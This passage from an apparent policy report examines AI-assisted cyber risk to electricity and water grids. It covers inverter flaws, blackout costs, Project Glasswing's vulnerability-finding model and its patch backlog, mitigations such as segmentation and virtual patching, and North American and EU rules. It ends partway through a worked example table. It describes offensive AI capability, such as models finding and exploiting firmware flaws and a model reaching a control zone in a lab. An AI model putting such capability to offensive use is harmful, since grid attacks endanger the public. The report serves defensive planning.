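Household solar equipment was also part of the Iberian cascade. One inverter company told the ENTSO-E panel that many small units had disconnected because of the high voltage. Similar devices had reacted in the same way to the same conditions, without any attack. A flaw or a faulty update could make devices behave just as uniformly while the grid is operating normally.

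A month before the blackout, Forescout (2025) published SUN:DOWN, a study of 46 new flaws in the products of three of the world's ten leading inverter makers. Forescout warned that attackers might take control of inverters and destabilise the grid. A home solar system produces little power, but Forescout points out that such systems together produce dozens of gigawatts. These systems are of many makes and in many countries, so no single flaw would give an attacker control of them all.

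Elektor's *Solar Power Inverters* reports that the companies have since addressed all 46 flaws. Some were in online services, which a manufacturer can fix on its own servers without visiting each installation. That makes them much easier to fix than flaws in relays, but an intruder in such a service may be able to reach every inverter connected to it. In Poland in 2025, by contrast, the attackers broke into wind and solar farms one by one, and the farms kept generating.

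About 80 percent of Europe's solar systems use Chinese inverters, according to pv magazine's *EU security doctrine highlights high risk dependency on Chinese solar inverters* (2025). In December 2025 the European Commission cited these inverters as an example of a security risk from concentrated supply and promised a coordinated assessment by the end of 2026. SolarPower Europe's *European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act* described a solar risk assessment as still under way. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese suppliers, called an assessment "about to be concluded" in its *Proposed amendments to the CSA2*.

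In April 2026, without waiting for the result, the Commission restricted EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. A spokesperson cited "concrete risks that require immediate mitigation" in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). The restriction covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major supplier, according to the International Energy Agency. China's commerce ministry strongly criticised the policy in May. The requirements take effect for grid-connected projects in November 2026, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

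The restriction should be affordable, since the Commission estimates that changing supplier adds less than 2 percent to a project's cost (Euronews, 2026). But the restriction leaves installed inverters in place, and officials call it a "first step". If owners replaced one inverter in 15 each year and never bought another Chinese one, Chinese inverters would still make up about 53 percent of the present stock after five years.

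Buying from manufacturers in a different country also addresses only part of the problem. It reduces the risk that a foreign government could order its manufacturers to interfere with their products, but it does not remove an accidental flaw in a library that European and Chinese makers both use. If buyers all moved to one or two European suppliers, the supply would be as concentrated as before. The IEA says an attack's effects could range from local disruption to lengthy blackouts. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, and the published flaw counts do not narrow it.

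### What a long blackout might cost

The best-known estimate of the economic damage comes from a hypothetical scenario in *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In the scenario, an attack damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC. Some areas recover within a day, while others wait for weeks.

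The estimated cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or about $2,600 for each person who loses power. In the most extreme version, the cost is more than $1 trillion. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion of the $243 billion, or about 9 percent, and businesses, households and governments would bear most of the rest.

Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and places it within the 1-in-200-year range of events that insurers must be able to withstand. At a 1-in-200 chance each year, the average cost would be about $1.2 billion a year, enough to justify substantial spending on prevention. At 1 in 2,000, it would be $120 million. There is too little evidence to choose between these probabilities, and Lloyd's has a financial interest in the subject because its members sell cyber insurance.

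The scenario is expensive because its generators burn out, as the one in Idaho did. The Iberian blackout covered two countries but damaged little equipment and lasted less than a day. An attack on firmware could fall between these two cases in severity. Crews might restore power by hand within hours, as they did in Ukraine, but then have to operate the grid for months without full remote control or protection.

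### How variety in equipment limits the damage

Even in the Lloyd's scenario, most of the attackers' attempts fail. They can reach vulnerable generators in only about a tenth of the places they infect, and protective relays defeat the attack at 57 percent of the compromised control rooms. These figures are hypothetical, but real grids contain equipment of many makes and ages, and Forescout's WAGO experiment showed that even two similar controllers can need different exploits.

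A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this variety helps. The calculation assumes that attackers can cause serious harm only if they control at least half of the devices of some kind, and that each separately written piece of firmware has a given chance of containing a flaw they can use. The table compares three markets in which every manufacturer has an equal share.

| Market | Chance of serious harm if each firmware has a 20% chance of a usable flaw | If the chance is 40% |
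|---|---|---|
| One manufacturer | 20% | 40% |
| Ten manufacturers, all with separate code | 3% | 37% |
| Ten manufacturers, five of which share a critical library | 20% | 41% |

The average share of devices open to attack in the 20 percent column is the same in all three markets, but variety changes how the failures are grouped. Having ten separate manufacturers makes small incidents more likely, because there is an 89 percent chance that at least one has a usable flaw, but it makes very large incidents much less likely. This trade-off is good for a grid because reserves and N-1 can absorb small failures.

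A shared component can undo this protection without anyone noticing. In the bottom row, a buyer sees ten brands, but one flaw in their shared library exposes half the market. Real products are rarely this uniform, because manufacturers include different versions of a library and switch on different features, so the flaw would not affect some of them. The CODESYS software in many brands of PLC probably carries a risk somewhere between the bottom two rows.

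AI could weaken the protection a grid gets from having a variety of manufacturers, even if they share nothing. Doubling the chance of a usable flaw doubles the risk with a single manufacturer, but with ten independent manufacturers it raises the risk about elevenfold, from 3 to 37 percent. Variety therefore protects a grid well while usable flaws are rare, but much less once attackers can find one in almost any product. The effect should be smaller in practice because attackers would still have to reach the devices and adapt an exploit to each product.

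The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes different devices fail together, such as a contractor's shared password. Spain's power plants had many owners but disconnected within seconds of one another. Variety also adds work, since a utility with ten makes of relay has to follow ten sets of advisories and train staff on all of them. The utility can get much of the benefit from two makes if their firmware is separate, but it can check this only if both suppliers disclose the components they use.

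## Project Glasswing and other programmes to find flaws first

A flaw in a shared library exposes the products of every manufacturer that uses it, so a single search of that library can protect them all, provided they install the fix. Defenders have an advantage because a manufacturer can search its own source code, while an attacker usually has only the compiled firmware, which cost Forescout about six times as much to analyse. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw and doesn't have to wait for anyone to test or install a fix, so defenders have to start searching well before attackers do.

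### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic tried to give defenders that lead on 7 April 2026, when it offered selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and Anthropic did not release it to the public. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the chip and network-equipment makers Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

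Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that the public could not use the model because no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Blocking only the dangerous requests is difficult because a defender proving that a flaw is real needs much the same work from the model as an attacker exploiting it.

The partners search their own software and fix what they find. Anthropic separately searches open-source projects. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each suspected flaw, and the project's maintainers receive a written report of those confirmed. Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Some have asked to receive all suspected flaws at once, without the outside check. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw but lets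 outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the record.

### Thousands of findings and 629 patches

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, but Mozilla's case shows that a large batch of flaws can be fixed quickly when the organisation searching for them also owns the code and employs the programmers.

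Progress on open-source projects has been much slower. The table gives the position on 2 November 2026, from the dashboard that Anthropic maintains.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
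| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

People are the bottleneck in both review and patching. The outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the suspected flaws, and maintainers had patched only 12 percent of those reported to them. Anthropic had not passed on many of the flaws the firms confirmed, some because they were duplicates and others because it lacked the capacity to write to the maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down.

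In October Anthropic changed its approach with OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans any open-source project that signs up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The service sends its reports to maintainers without a human check. This removes the bottleneck of human review but leaves the checking to volunteer maintainers, who are already short of time.

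### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, published the harshest review of the project on 9 November. The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in early September. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws that the ledger did not mark as fixed. Anthropic had not replied to his request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November.

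The count of 217 is accurate but probably understates the number of fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that the 217 are part of the 629, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The trend also looks better on that measure. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026), had noted 421 patches on the dashboard in September, so maintainers had added about 208 in two months, not 15.

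Even at a rate of 208 every two months, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, assuming Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller because some of those reports are mistaken or describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

VulnCheck also points out that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own. The increase therefore reflects poor bookkeeping, or many findings that stem from the same mistakes, and doesn't measure how often outsiders rediscover a flaw.

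The criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were real, but that rate covers only the findings the outside firms checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Curl is among the most carefully examined open-source projects, so an obscure industrial library would probably yield more real flaws, but its maintainers would have less time to separate them from the false ones.

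VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic and says attackers have exploited only two of those flaws. At the general exploitation rate of about 1.4 percent, the number would be about six. VulnCheck treats the low figure as a reason to doubt the danger, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which is the purpose of the project.

Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, writing in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). That is a fair description of the open-source work. The partners' fixes to their own products could be much more important, but neither count includes them.

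### How far the search reaches into grid firmware

The launch partners included no utilities or makers of protective relays, and critics worried that such equipment would be left out. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the security of open-source software and operational technology may fall behind.

Glasswing has helped open-source software more than that warning suggests, including some used in industrial equipment. Its dashboard lists flaws in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and in open62541, a library for OPC UA, a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. Fixing either library could eventually protect controllers from many manufacturers. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the upstream project has a fix, and much of the delay comes after that, as the libIEC61850 case shows.

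Most code that relay makers write themselves is proprietary, so only the maker can search its source. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and hardware, but did not name them. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hitachi joined that month. Its subsidiary Hitachi Energy made the RTUs that attackers disabled at Polish wind and solar farms, so at least one important supplier of grid equipment now belongs to a group with access to the model.

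Membership doesn't prove that Hitachi has searched its RTU firmware. If it has, any flaws it fixed would be missing from Anthropic's dashboard, and a utility would learn of them only from Hitachi's advisories. Utilities could test for such a search over the next year by checking whether Hitachi Energy publishes more advisories for old products than it did before June 2026.

Unauthenticated protocols such as Modbus, and default passwords like those on the Polish RTUs, would remain even if a manufacturer found and fixed every coding mistake in its firmware.

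### DARPA's contest and OpenAI's access scheme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws beyond those planted. The average task cost about $152.

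DARPA knew how many flaws it had planted, so it could calculate that the systems missed 23 percent of them. Nobody can calculate this figure for Glasswing. The planted flaws may have been easier to find than old mistakes that have survived years of review, so the systems could miss a larger share of the flaws in real firmware.

The contest systems patched about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found, while maintainers have patched 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported. The contest systems used the weaker models available in 2025, so a lack of AI ability can't explain the difference. Their patches only had to pass the organisers' tests, whereas a maintainer has to understand a patch, check that it doesn't break other people's products and support it for years. AI can shorten some of this work, but someone still has to accept responsibility for the patch.

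OpenAI restricts access differently. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, announced in February 2026, security professionals and teams who verify their identity can use its models with fewer restrictions. In April OpenAI said it was extending the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests. It also said its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 high or critical flaws. That total is for the tool, not the access scheme, and isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 629, which covers only fixes by open-source maintainers.

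A small relay maker is more likely to get into a scheme that verifies applicants than into one that selects important organisations, but a verification scheme also has a higher risk of admitting an attacker with a convincing identity. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with its own verification programme and created three levels of access.

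### Help for utilities

Access to a model is of limited use to a utility with nobody to act on the results. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that most water utilities cannot afford to employ security teams or install fixes quickly. Several programmes in the second half of 2026 tried to help utilities with some of this work.

The White House launched its pilot, Project Watershed 250, on 31 August, after attacks on water systems in several states. Texas is the first state to take part (Texas Cyber Command, *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot*, 2026). Utilities receive free AI tools, advice from private companies and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses (Abdullahi, *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*, 2026). The pilot lasts six months and may then expand to the rest of the country (Sabin,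 *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, 2026). Its results should be available around March 2027. The most useful figure would be how many of the weaknesses found at the start remained at the end.

Anthropic announced its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October. The program will provide companies that protect operational technology with Anthropic's best models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. The eleven founding partners include four consulting firms (Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC) and five security firms (Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Insane Cyber, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). Only Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, a leading maker of PLCs, are mainly equipment manufacturers.

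The consulting and security firms can find exposed controllers, change default passwords and separate networks, but they can't correct the firmware in a customer's relay. Real attacks suggest that the work they can do is more urgent than fixing firmware. Anthropic says that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic did not say whether partners get the models free or who pays for the computing. It is also unclear how they will test fixes without disrupting a utility's operations. A programme that finds a hundred flaws at a power company but has no spare equipment for testing updates would mostly add to the company's backlog.

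Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, announced the third programme on 20 October. Their Community Cyber Resilience Foundation will spend $10 million on up to 500 American water, electricity and gas utilities. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that Dragos will supply tools that identify the devices on a network and ways to address their flaws, Accenture will install the tools, and SANS will train the staff. Utilities qualify if their annual revenue is below $100 million, and the founders say 97 percent of utilities are below that limit.

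If the foundation reaches all 500 recipients, it will spend an average of $20,000 on each. That could pay for a useful inventory and some training, but not for replacing many old controllers. Even if all of them were water systems, the foundation would reach only about 0.3 percent of the country's water systems. The sponsors may gain customers from the programme, but a small utility that has never had a list of its devices would still benefit.

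Neither the White House pilot nor the foundation depends mainly on finding new flaws. This is a strength, because a utility that has changed its passwords and disconnected an exposed controller stays better protected against later AI models too.

### How long a head start lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, the best models' scores rose from below 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

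Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly owners install fixes. The table is based on a constant daily chance of patching, as in Lohn and Jackson's model, and on the generous assumption that defenders have a fix ready on the first day.

| Time for owners to patch half their devices | Patched after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days (ordinary software) | 57% | 77% | 92% |
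| 1 year | 21% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 years | 7% | 13% | 21% |

A head start of seven months would protect most ordinary computers but leave two thirds or more of slowly updated equipment exposed. Grid suppliers also started later than the launch partners. If open-weight models equivalent to Mythos appeared between August and November, as AISI's gap implies, a supplier that joined in June had a lead of only two to five months. If half of its devices were patched within a year, that lead would protect 11 to 25 percent of them.

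Withholding a model still helps, because owners can patch more devices with each month of delay. Glasswing partners already use Mythos to check new software before release, and a flaw removed then never needs a field update. Since new relays will stay in service for decades, a manufacturer might do more good for grids by thoroughly searching its next product for flaws than by searching one it stopped selling ten years ago.

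Restricting access also leaves defenders outside the programme to use weaker models or wait, and the organisations with the least money are the least likely to be inside. War on the Rocks doubts that such restrictions can contain this kind of capability for long. The best policy may therefore be to widen access steadily, starting with manufacturers of equipment that takes years to update, because they need the most lead time.

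### Equipment with no vendor left

Anthropic's process depends on a maintainer who can receive a report and write a fix. If a manufacturer has closed and nobody maintains its code, there is no obvious person or organisation to tell about a confirmed flaw. Publishing the flaw after 90 days would alert attackers as well as owners, and many owners would not know they had the device.

Through the infrastructure programmes, Dragos and Nozomi could privately warn the owners of an abandoned device, because the tools they sell identify the equipment on a customer's network. The warnings would reach only their own customers and the utilities that receive free tools, but those owners would have time to isolate the device before an advisory appeared.

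Once the owner of an abandoned device knows that it is unsafe, searching for more flaws has little value. INL, the Idaho laboratory that ran the Aurora test, argues that the rising cost of continual monitoring and response makes it more attractive to redesign systems so that even a successful attack does limited harm. One confirmed flaw that lets an attacker take over an abandoned relay is enough to justify considering the expense of a redesign, and finding ten more would rarely change the decision.

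## Rules and engineering for devices that cannot be patched in time

Owners who can't get a fix in time can still make a flaw harder to reach, harder to exploit or less harmful. Most ways to do this predate AI, and security agencies have recommended them again in response to AI-assisted attacks. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* summarises an alert that CISA published on 30 November 2026, after responding to numerous attacks by intruders using AI agents. CISA found that the agents change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the tactics or the kinds of vulnerability involved. Canada's cyber agency likewise wrote that such agents do "not make established cyber security practices obsolete".

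### Taking devices off the internet

The cheapest measure is to remove a controller's direct internet connection and make staff and contractors log in through one well-guarded gateway. This limits attackers' ability to reach the devices, which is the second condition for systemic risk. Ampyx Cyber, which advises utilities on grid security rules, argues that exposure is the one part of the problem an owner fully controls. It cites Censys, a company that scans the internet, which counted 134,000 exposed industrial systems. That is about twice the number Rodda and Mavroudis found in 2025, but the two counts may cover different kinds of device, so exposure has not necessarily doubled.

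The gateway can have flaws too. In Poland the attackers entered through firewalls that also provided remote access. But the owner of a supported gateway can usually update it within days and without a power outage, whereas updating a relay takes 526 days in the middle case for libIEC61850. An owner who lets the gateway's support lapse loses this advantage. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that state attackers use unsupported firewalls, routers and similar equipment to reach newer systems behind them.

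Gateways can also create a new shared weakness. If 500 utilities protect different controllers with the same gateway, one flaw in it may give attackers a way into all 500. The utilities are still safer than they would be with exposed controllers, provided they update the gateway quickly.

### Dividing and isolating networks

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them, so that an intruder in one zone can't easily reach the rest. Suppose a utility has 20 substations and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking into each. If all 20 share an undivided network, the attacker can reach every substation by breaking into one, and the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 99.9 percent. If each substation is a separate zone, the attacker still gets into six on average, but has only about a 5 percent chance of getting into ten or more.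 A grid can usually survive the loss of a few substations, so segmentation helps most against the largest failures.

These attempts would not be independent if the same firewall or password protected every zone. Booz Allen's laboratory had separate zones, but a model reached the control zone in 16 minutes. Segmentation works best when the barriers differ and somebody monitors the traffic between zones.

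On 28 July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a guide to isolating vital equipment, and WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* lists CISA among the agencies behind it. The guide distinguishes physical separation, in which vital systems share no switches, routers or computers with other networks, from isolation, the ability to disconnect those systems and keep working. Many companies divide their networks with virtual local area networks (VLANs), which are settings on shared equipment. The guide calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim measure, because an attacker who takes over the shared equipment can change the settings.

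The guide illustrates isolation with a fictitious electricity transmission company that disconnects in five steps as a threat grows:

1. It blocks remote workers from the control network.
2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts every connection between office and control systems.
4. It cuts less important links to other operators' control networks.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

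A company has to build and test this ability beforehand. If its control room depends on an office server for logins, backups or the correct time, the control room would fail when staff cut the link. The guide recommends testing all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss dependencies among them. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan.

Physical separation is expensive because it requires duplicate equipment, and a utility spread over a large area may have to rent its communication lines. The guide advises such a utility to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt its traffic with dedicated devices rather than the encryption built into its OT equipment. Isolation can also cause systems to miss updates, and staff who carry files in on USB drives may introduce malware.

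### Filtering attacks in front of a device

Virtual patching leaves the vulnerable device unchanged and puts a filter in front of it. The filter, usually a firewall or a network sensor working with one, inspects each message and blocks those that match a known attack. Attackers can still send messages towards the device, but they can't easily exploit the flaw those attacks target.

For equipment that can't restart on demand, Nozomi Networks' *Zero-Days at AI Speed* recommends putting a filter in place quickly and leaving the real patch for planned maintenance. Nozomi, which sells industrial network monitoring, calls speed "the only structural defense", but for OT it means adding the filter quickly. In practice, this largely agrees with Ampyx Cyber's view that utilities cannot solve the problem by patching. Nozomi suggests measuring the time until the owner has either installed a patch or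 verified another protection.

In the middle case for libIEC61850, CISA's advisory came on day 76 and the relay received its update on day 526. A filter that took two weeks to set up after the advisory would be working by day 90. The device would then already be protected against an attacker who needed 24 days after the advisory to write an exploit. An attacker who noticed the public fix immediately and wrote an exploit in a day could use it for 89 days, instead of 525 without the filter.

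These figures depend on the filter recognising every version of the attack. AI may help attackers vary an exploit until it passes a narrow filter, but it can also help defenders. Anthropic's model, for example, wrote detection rules for the EDK II flaw along with the patch. A filter for a known flaw also won't stop an attack on a different flaw that only the attacker knows about.

A stricter filter allows only expected messages from approved computers. It can block some previously unseen attacks and limit who sends commands to a device that doesn't check the sender's identity. It can't distinguish a legitimate command from the same command sent by an intruder who controls an approved computer.

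A filter can also block essential messages. Some messages between relays have to arrive within about three milliseconds, and blocking one by mistake could stop a breaker from opening during a fault. A filter is usually safer where outside traffic enters the substation, but there it can't stop an attacker who is already inside.

### Repairing firmware without the manufacturer

DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme set out to repair old compiled software when the source code or build tools are missing. Its researchers work on software that finds the faulty instructions, changes as few of them as possible and checks that the rest of the program behaves as before. A small change is easier to test than a complete new version, which may alter many unrelated functions.

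Micropatching mainly saves the time spent waiting for suppliers. If a repair takes 30 days to write, and testing takes 90 days and the wait for an outage 180, as in the middle case, a relay would receive it after 300 days instead of 526. Equipment whose maker has closed would gain more, since it would otherwise never get a fix. But 300 days is a long exposure, so the owner would still need other protection until the repair is installed.

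Responsibility is a harder problem, because a utility that alters a protective relay may lose the manufacturer's support and will have to explain the change if the relay later fails to clear a fault. Each firmware version may need its own repair and tests. Signature checks, like the one available on many of the Polish RTUs, would reject an unofficial repair, and an owner shouldn't turn off such a check just to install one. Manufacturers could arrange for someone else to sign repairs if they go out of business or end support.

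### Manual operation and safer designs

When digital controls fail, staff can sometimes run equipment by hand, as crews did in Ukraine in 2015. This makes the fourth condition, that damage spreads faster than operators recover, less likely to hold. Through its CI Fortify programme, CISA asks operators to prepare to run isolated "for weeks to months" and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual control, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the control network.

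Practice takes staff time, and a utility that has automated most of its substations may no longer employ enough people to visit them all. Outside help may also be scarce. In a Reuters survey cited by Ampyx Cyber, most of the 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms reported 30 to 100 percent more breaches in October 2026 than in October 2025 or the rest of 2026. A regional attack would make many utilities compete for the same specialists.

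Manual operation shortens an outage but is too slow to stop a cascade as fast as the Iberian one. Protection against such a cascade has to act automatically and keep working when other devices are compromised.

Idaho National Laboratory's method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, starts with the few physical disasters an owner most needs to avoid, such as the destruction of a large generator. Engineers map the equipment, people and suppliers involved, work out how an attacker could cause each event, and change the design to prevent it or limit the harm. For a generator, they might add a separate device, with no network connection or programmable firmware, that stops a breaker from closing when the generator is out of step with the grid. The device is meant to prevent the kind of damage seen in the Aurora test even if an attacker controls the main relay.

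The protection doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the attacker will use, so it loses little value as AI finds more flaws. But the analysis needs engineers who understand both the plant and likely attacks, and it covers only the disasters they think of. Added hardware also needs maintenance and can fail. The method makes the most sense for generators, large transformers and other equipment that would take months to replace.

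### What North American grid rules require

Many of these measures are voluntary for utilities. The main binding rules for the North American transmission grid are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves in the United States. They classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact according to what the systems control. Systems at large control centres, the biggest power stations and the most important substations are typically rated high or medium.

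The CIP-007 standard gives owners of high- and medium-impact systems 35 days to assess each new security patch, then another 35 days to install it or to write or update a dated plan for reducing the risk. An owner can therefore comply without installing the patch in those 70 days, which is sensible for a relay that can only be patched during an outage. The plan must state what the owner will do and by when, and a senior manager must approve any extension.

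The countdown starts when a patch becomes available, not when a flaw is published. In the middle case for libIEC61850, the manufacturer wouldn't have built new firmware until day 256, so the 35-day assessment couldn't begin before then. A device that nobody updates may have no patch source to track, and the countdown may never start. Other CIP rules still restrict access to the device and require periodic checks for vulnerabilities.

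A newer standard, CIP-015, requires owners to watch for unusual traffic inside their protected networks. According to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, FERC approved the standard's second version on 10 August 2026 without changing an already slow schedule. The duties begin on 1 October 2028 for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems with outside network connections at control centres. Connected medium-impact systems elsewhere, such as those in substations, follow in October 2030, and the last supporting systems in October 2031. AI models will probably have advanced through many generations by then, and owners who wait for the deadlines will spend years without monitoring that could reveal an attack.

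Low-impact systems have lighter duties, with no patch deadlines and no required monitoring under CIP-015. Local distribution networks mostly fall outside the CIP standards. A shared flaw can affect many small sites at once, even if each site matters little to the grid. Thirty 50-megawatt solar farms may each count as low impact, yet together they can produce 1,500 megawatts, the size at which a single power station normally reaches the medium-impact category.

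The rules partly address this by also counting the total generation that a control centre manages. But Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC staff found shared control centres rated low impact and new generators running before their owners had registered them. A wrong rating could exempt a computer that controls dozens of plants from the stricter duties. Correcting these ratings would probably reduce systemic risk more than shortening the 35-day deadlines.

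NERC's response to the growth of AI has been slower than CISA's or the NCSC's. In a paper on connecting AI data centres to the grid, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that NERC has issued only a voluntary guideline and that binding standards are years away. The institute also says that most of the equipment vulnerable to AI-assisted attack is outside FERC's authority.

### CISA's directives and whom they bind

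CISA can set much shorter deadlines, but only for federal civilian agencies. Its Directive 26-02, issued in February 2026, gave agencies three months to list unsupported devices at the edge of their networks and a year to replace those already out of support, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

Directive 26-04 followed on 10 June, partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack. CISA (2026) tells agencies to rank flaws by whether the device is exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check for signs of intrusion, but they can leave some low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch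 by Risk, Not Severity*).

A three-day deadline is unrealistic for most relay firmware, but the ranking suits utilities well because so few flaws need immediate action. Disconnecting a device from the internet may also move its flaws into a less urgent group, giving the owner time to test a patch properly.

CISA encourages everyone to adopt similar policies. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* explains that CISA's directives do not bind investor-owned, municipal or cooperative utilities, or any water system. CISA has no power to enforce its directives, and the agencies they bind often miss the deadlines. A government audit found that 88 of 102 agencies had not fully carried out an earlier directive on cloud services by its June 2025 deadline, and 78 still had not by February 2026.

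In October 2026 an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, asked CISA for a directive specifically on OT. The directive would require agencies to put a senior official in charge of OT and prioritize measures such as changing default passwords, dividing networks and making backups. Utilities would not have to comply, though the directive could influence what buyers and other regulators expect.

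### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities in products sold from 11 December 2027 for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The support period must reflect how long buyers can reasonably expect to use the product. According to the law's introduction, industrial control systems often last much longer than five years. A relay supported for ten years would still be unsupported for more than half of a 25-year service life.

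The Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively using. These duties apply from 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such an attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Owners of old relays could therefore learn of attacks sooner, but the rule does not require manufacturers to report a flaw that researchers have published if nobody is known to have used it.

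The support rules don't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone later modifies them substantially. This spares manufacturers from redesigning equipment they may no longer understand, but leaves most of the existing grid uncovered. If utilities replaced 4 percent of their original relays each year from 2028 and the Act covered every replacement, 60 percent of the relays would still be uncovered in 2038.

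### A worked example: an unsupported relay gateway

Suppose a substation gateway passes commands from a control centre to eight relays and lets a maintenance contractor log in remotely. Its manufacturer ended support in 2023. On 1 December 2026 a researcher discloses a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the gateway without a password. No patch exists, and nobody has reported an attack.

| Where the gateway is | What the rules require |
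|---|---|
| Medium-impact US substation | Continued access controls and periodic vulnerability checks, but no patch deadline if there is no patch source |
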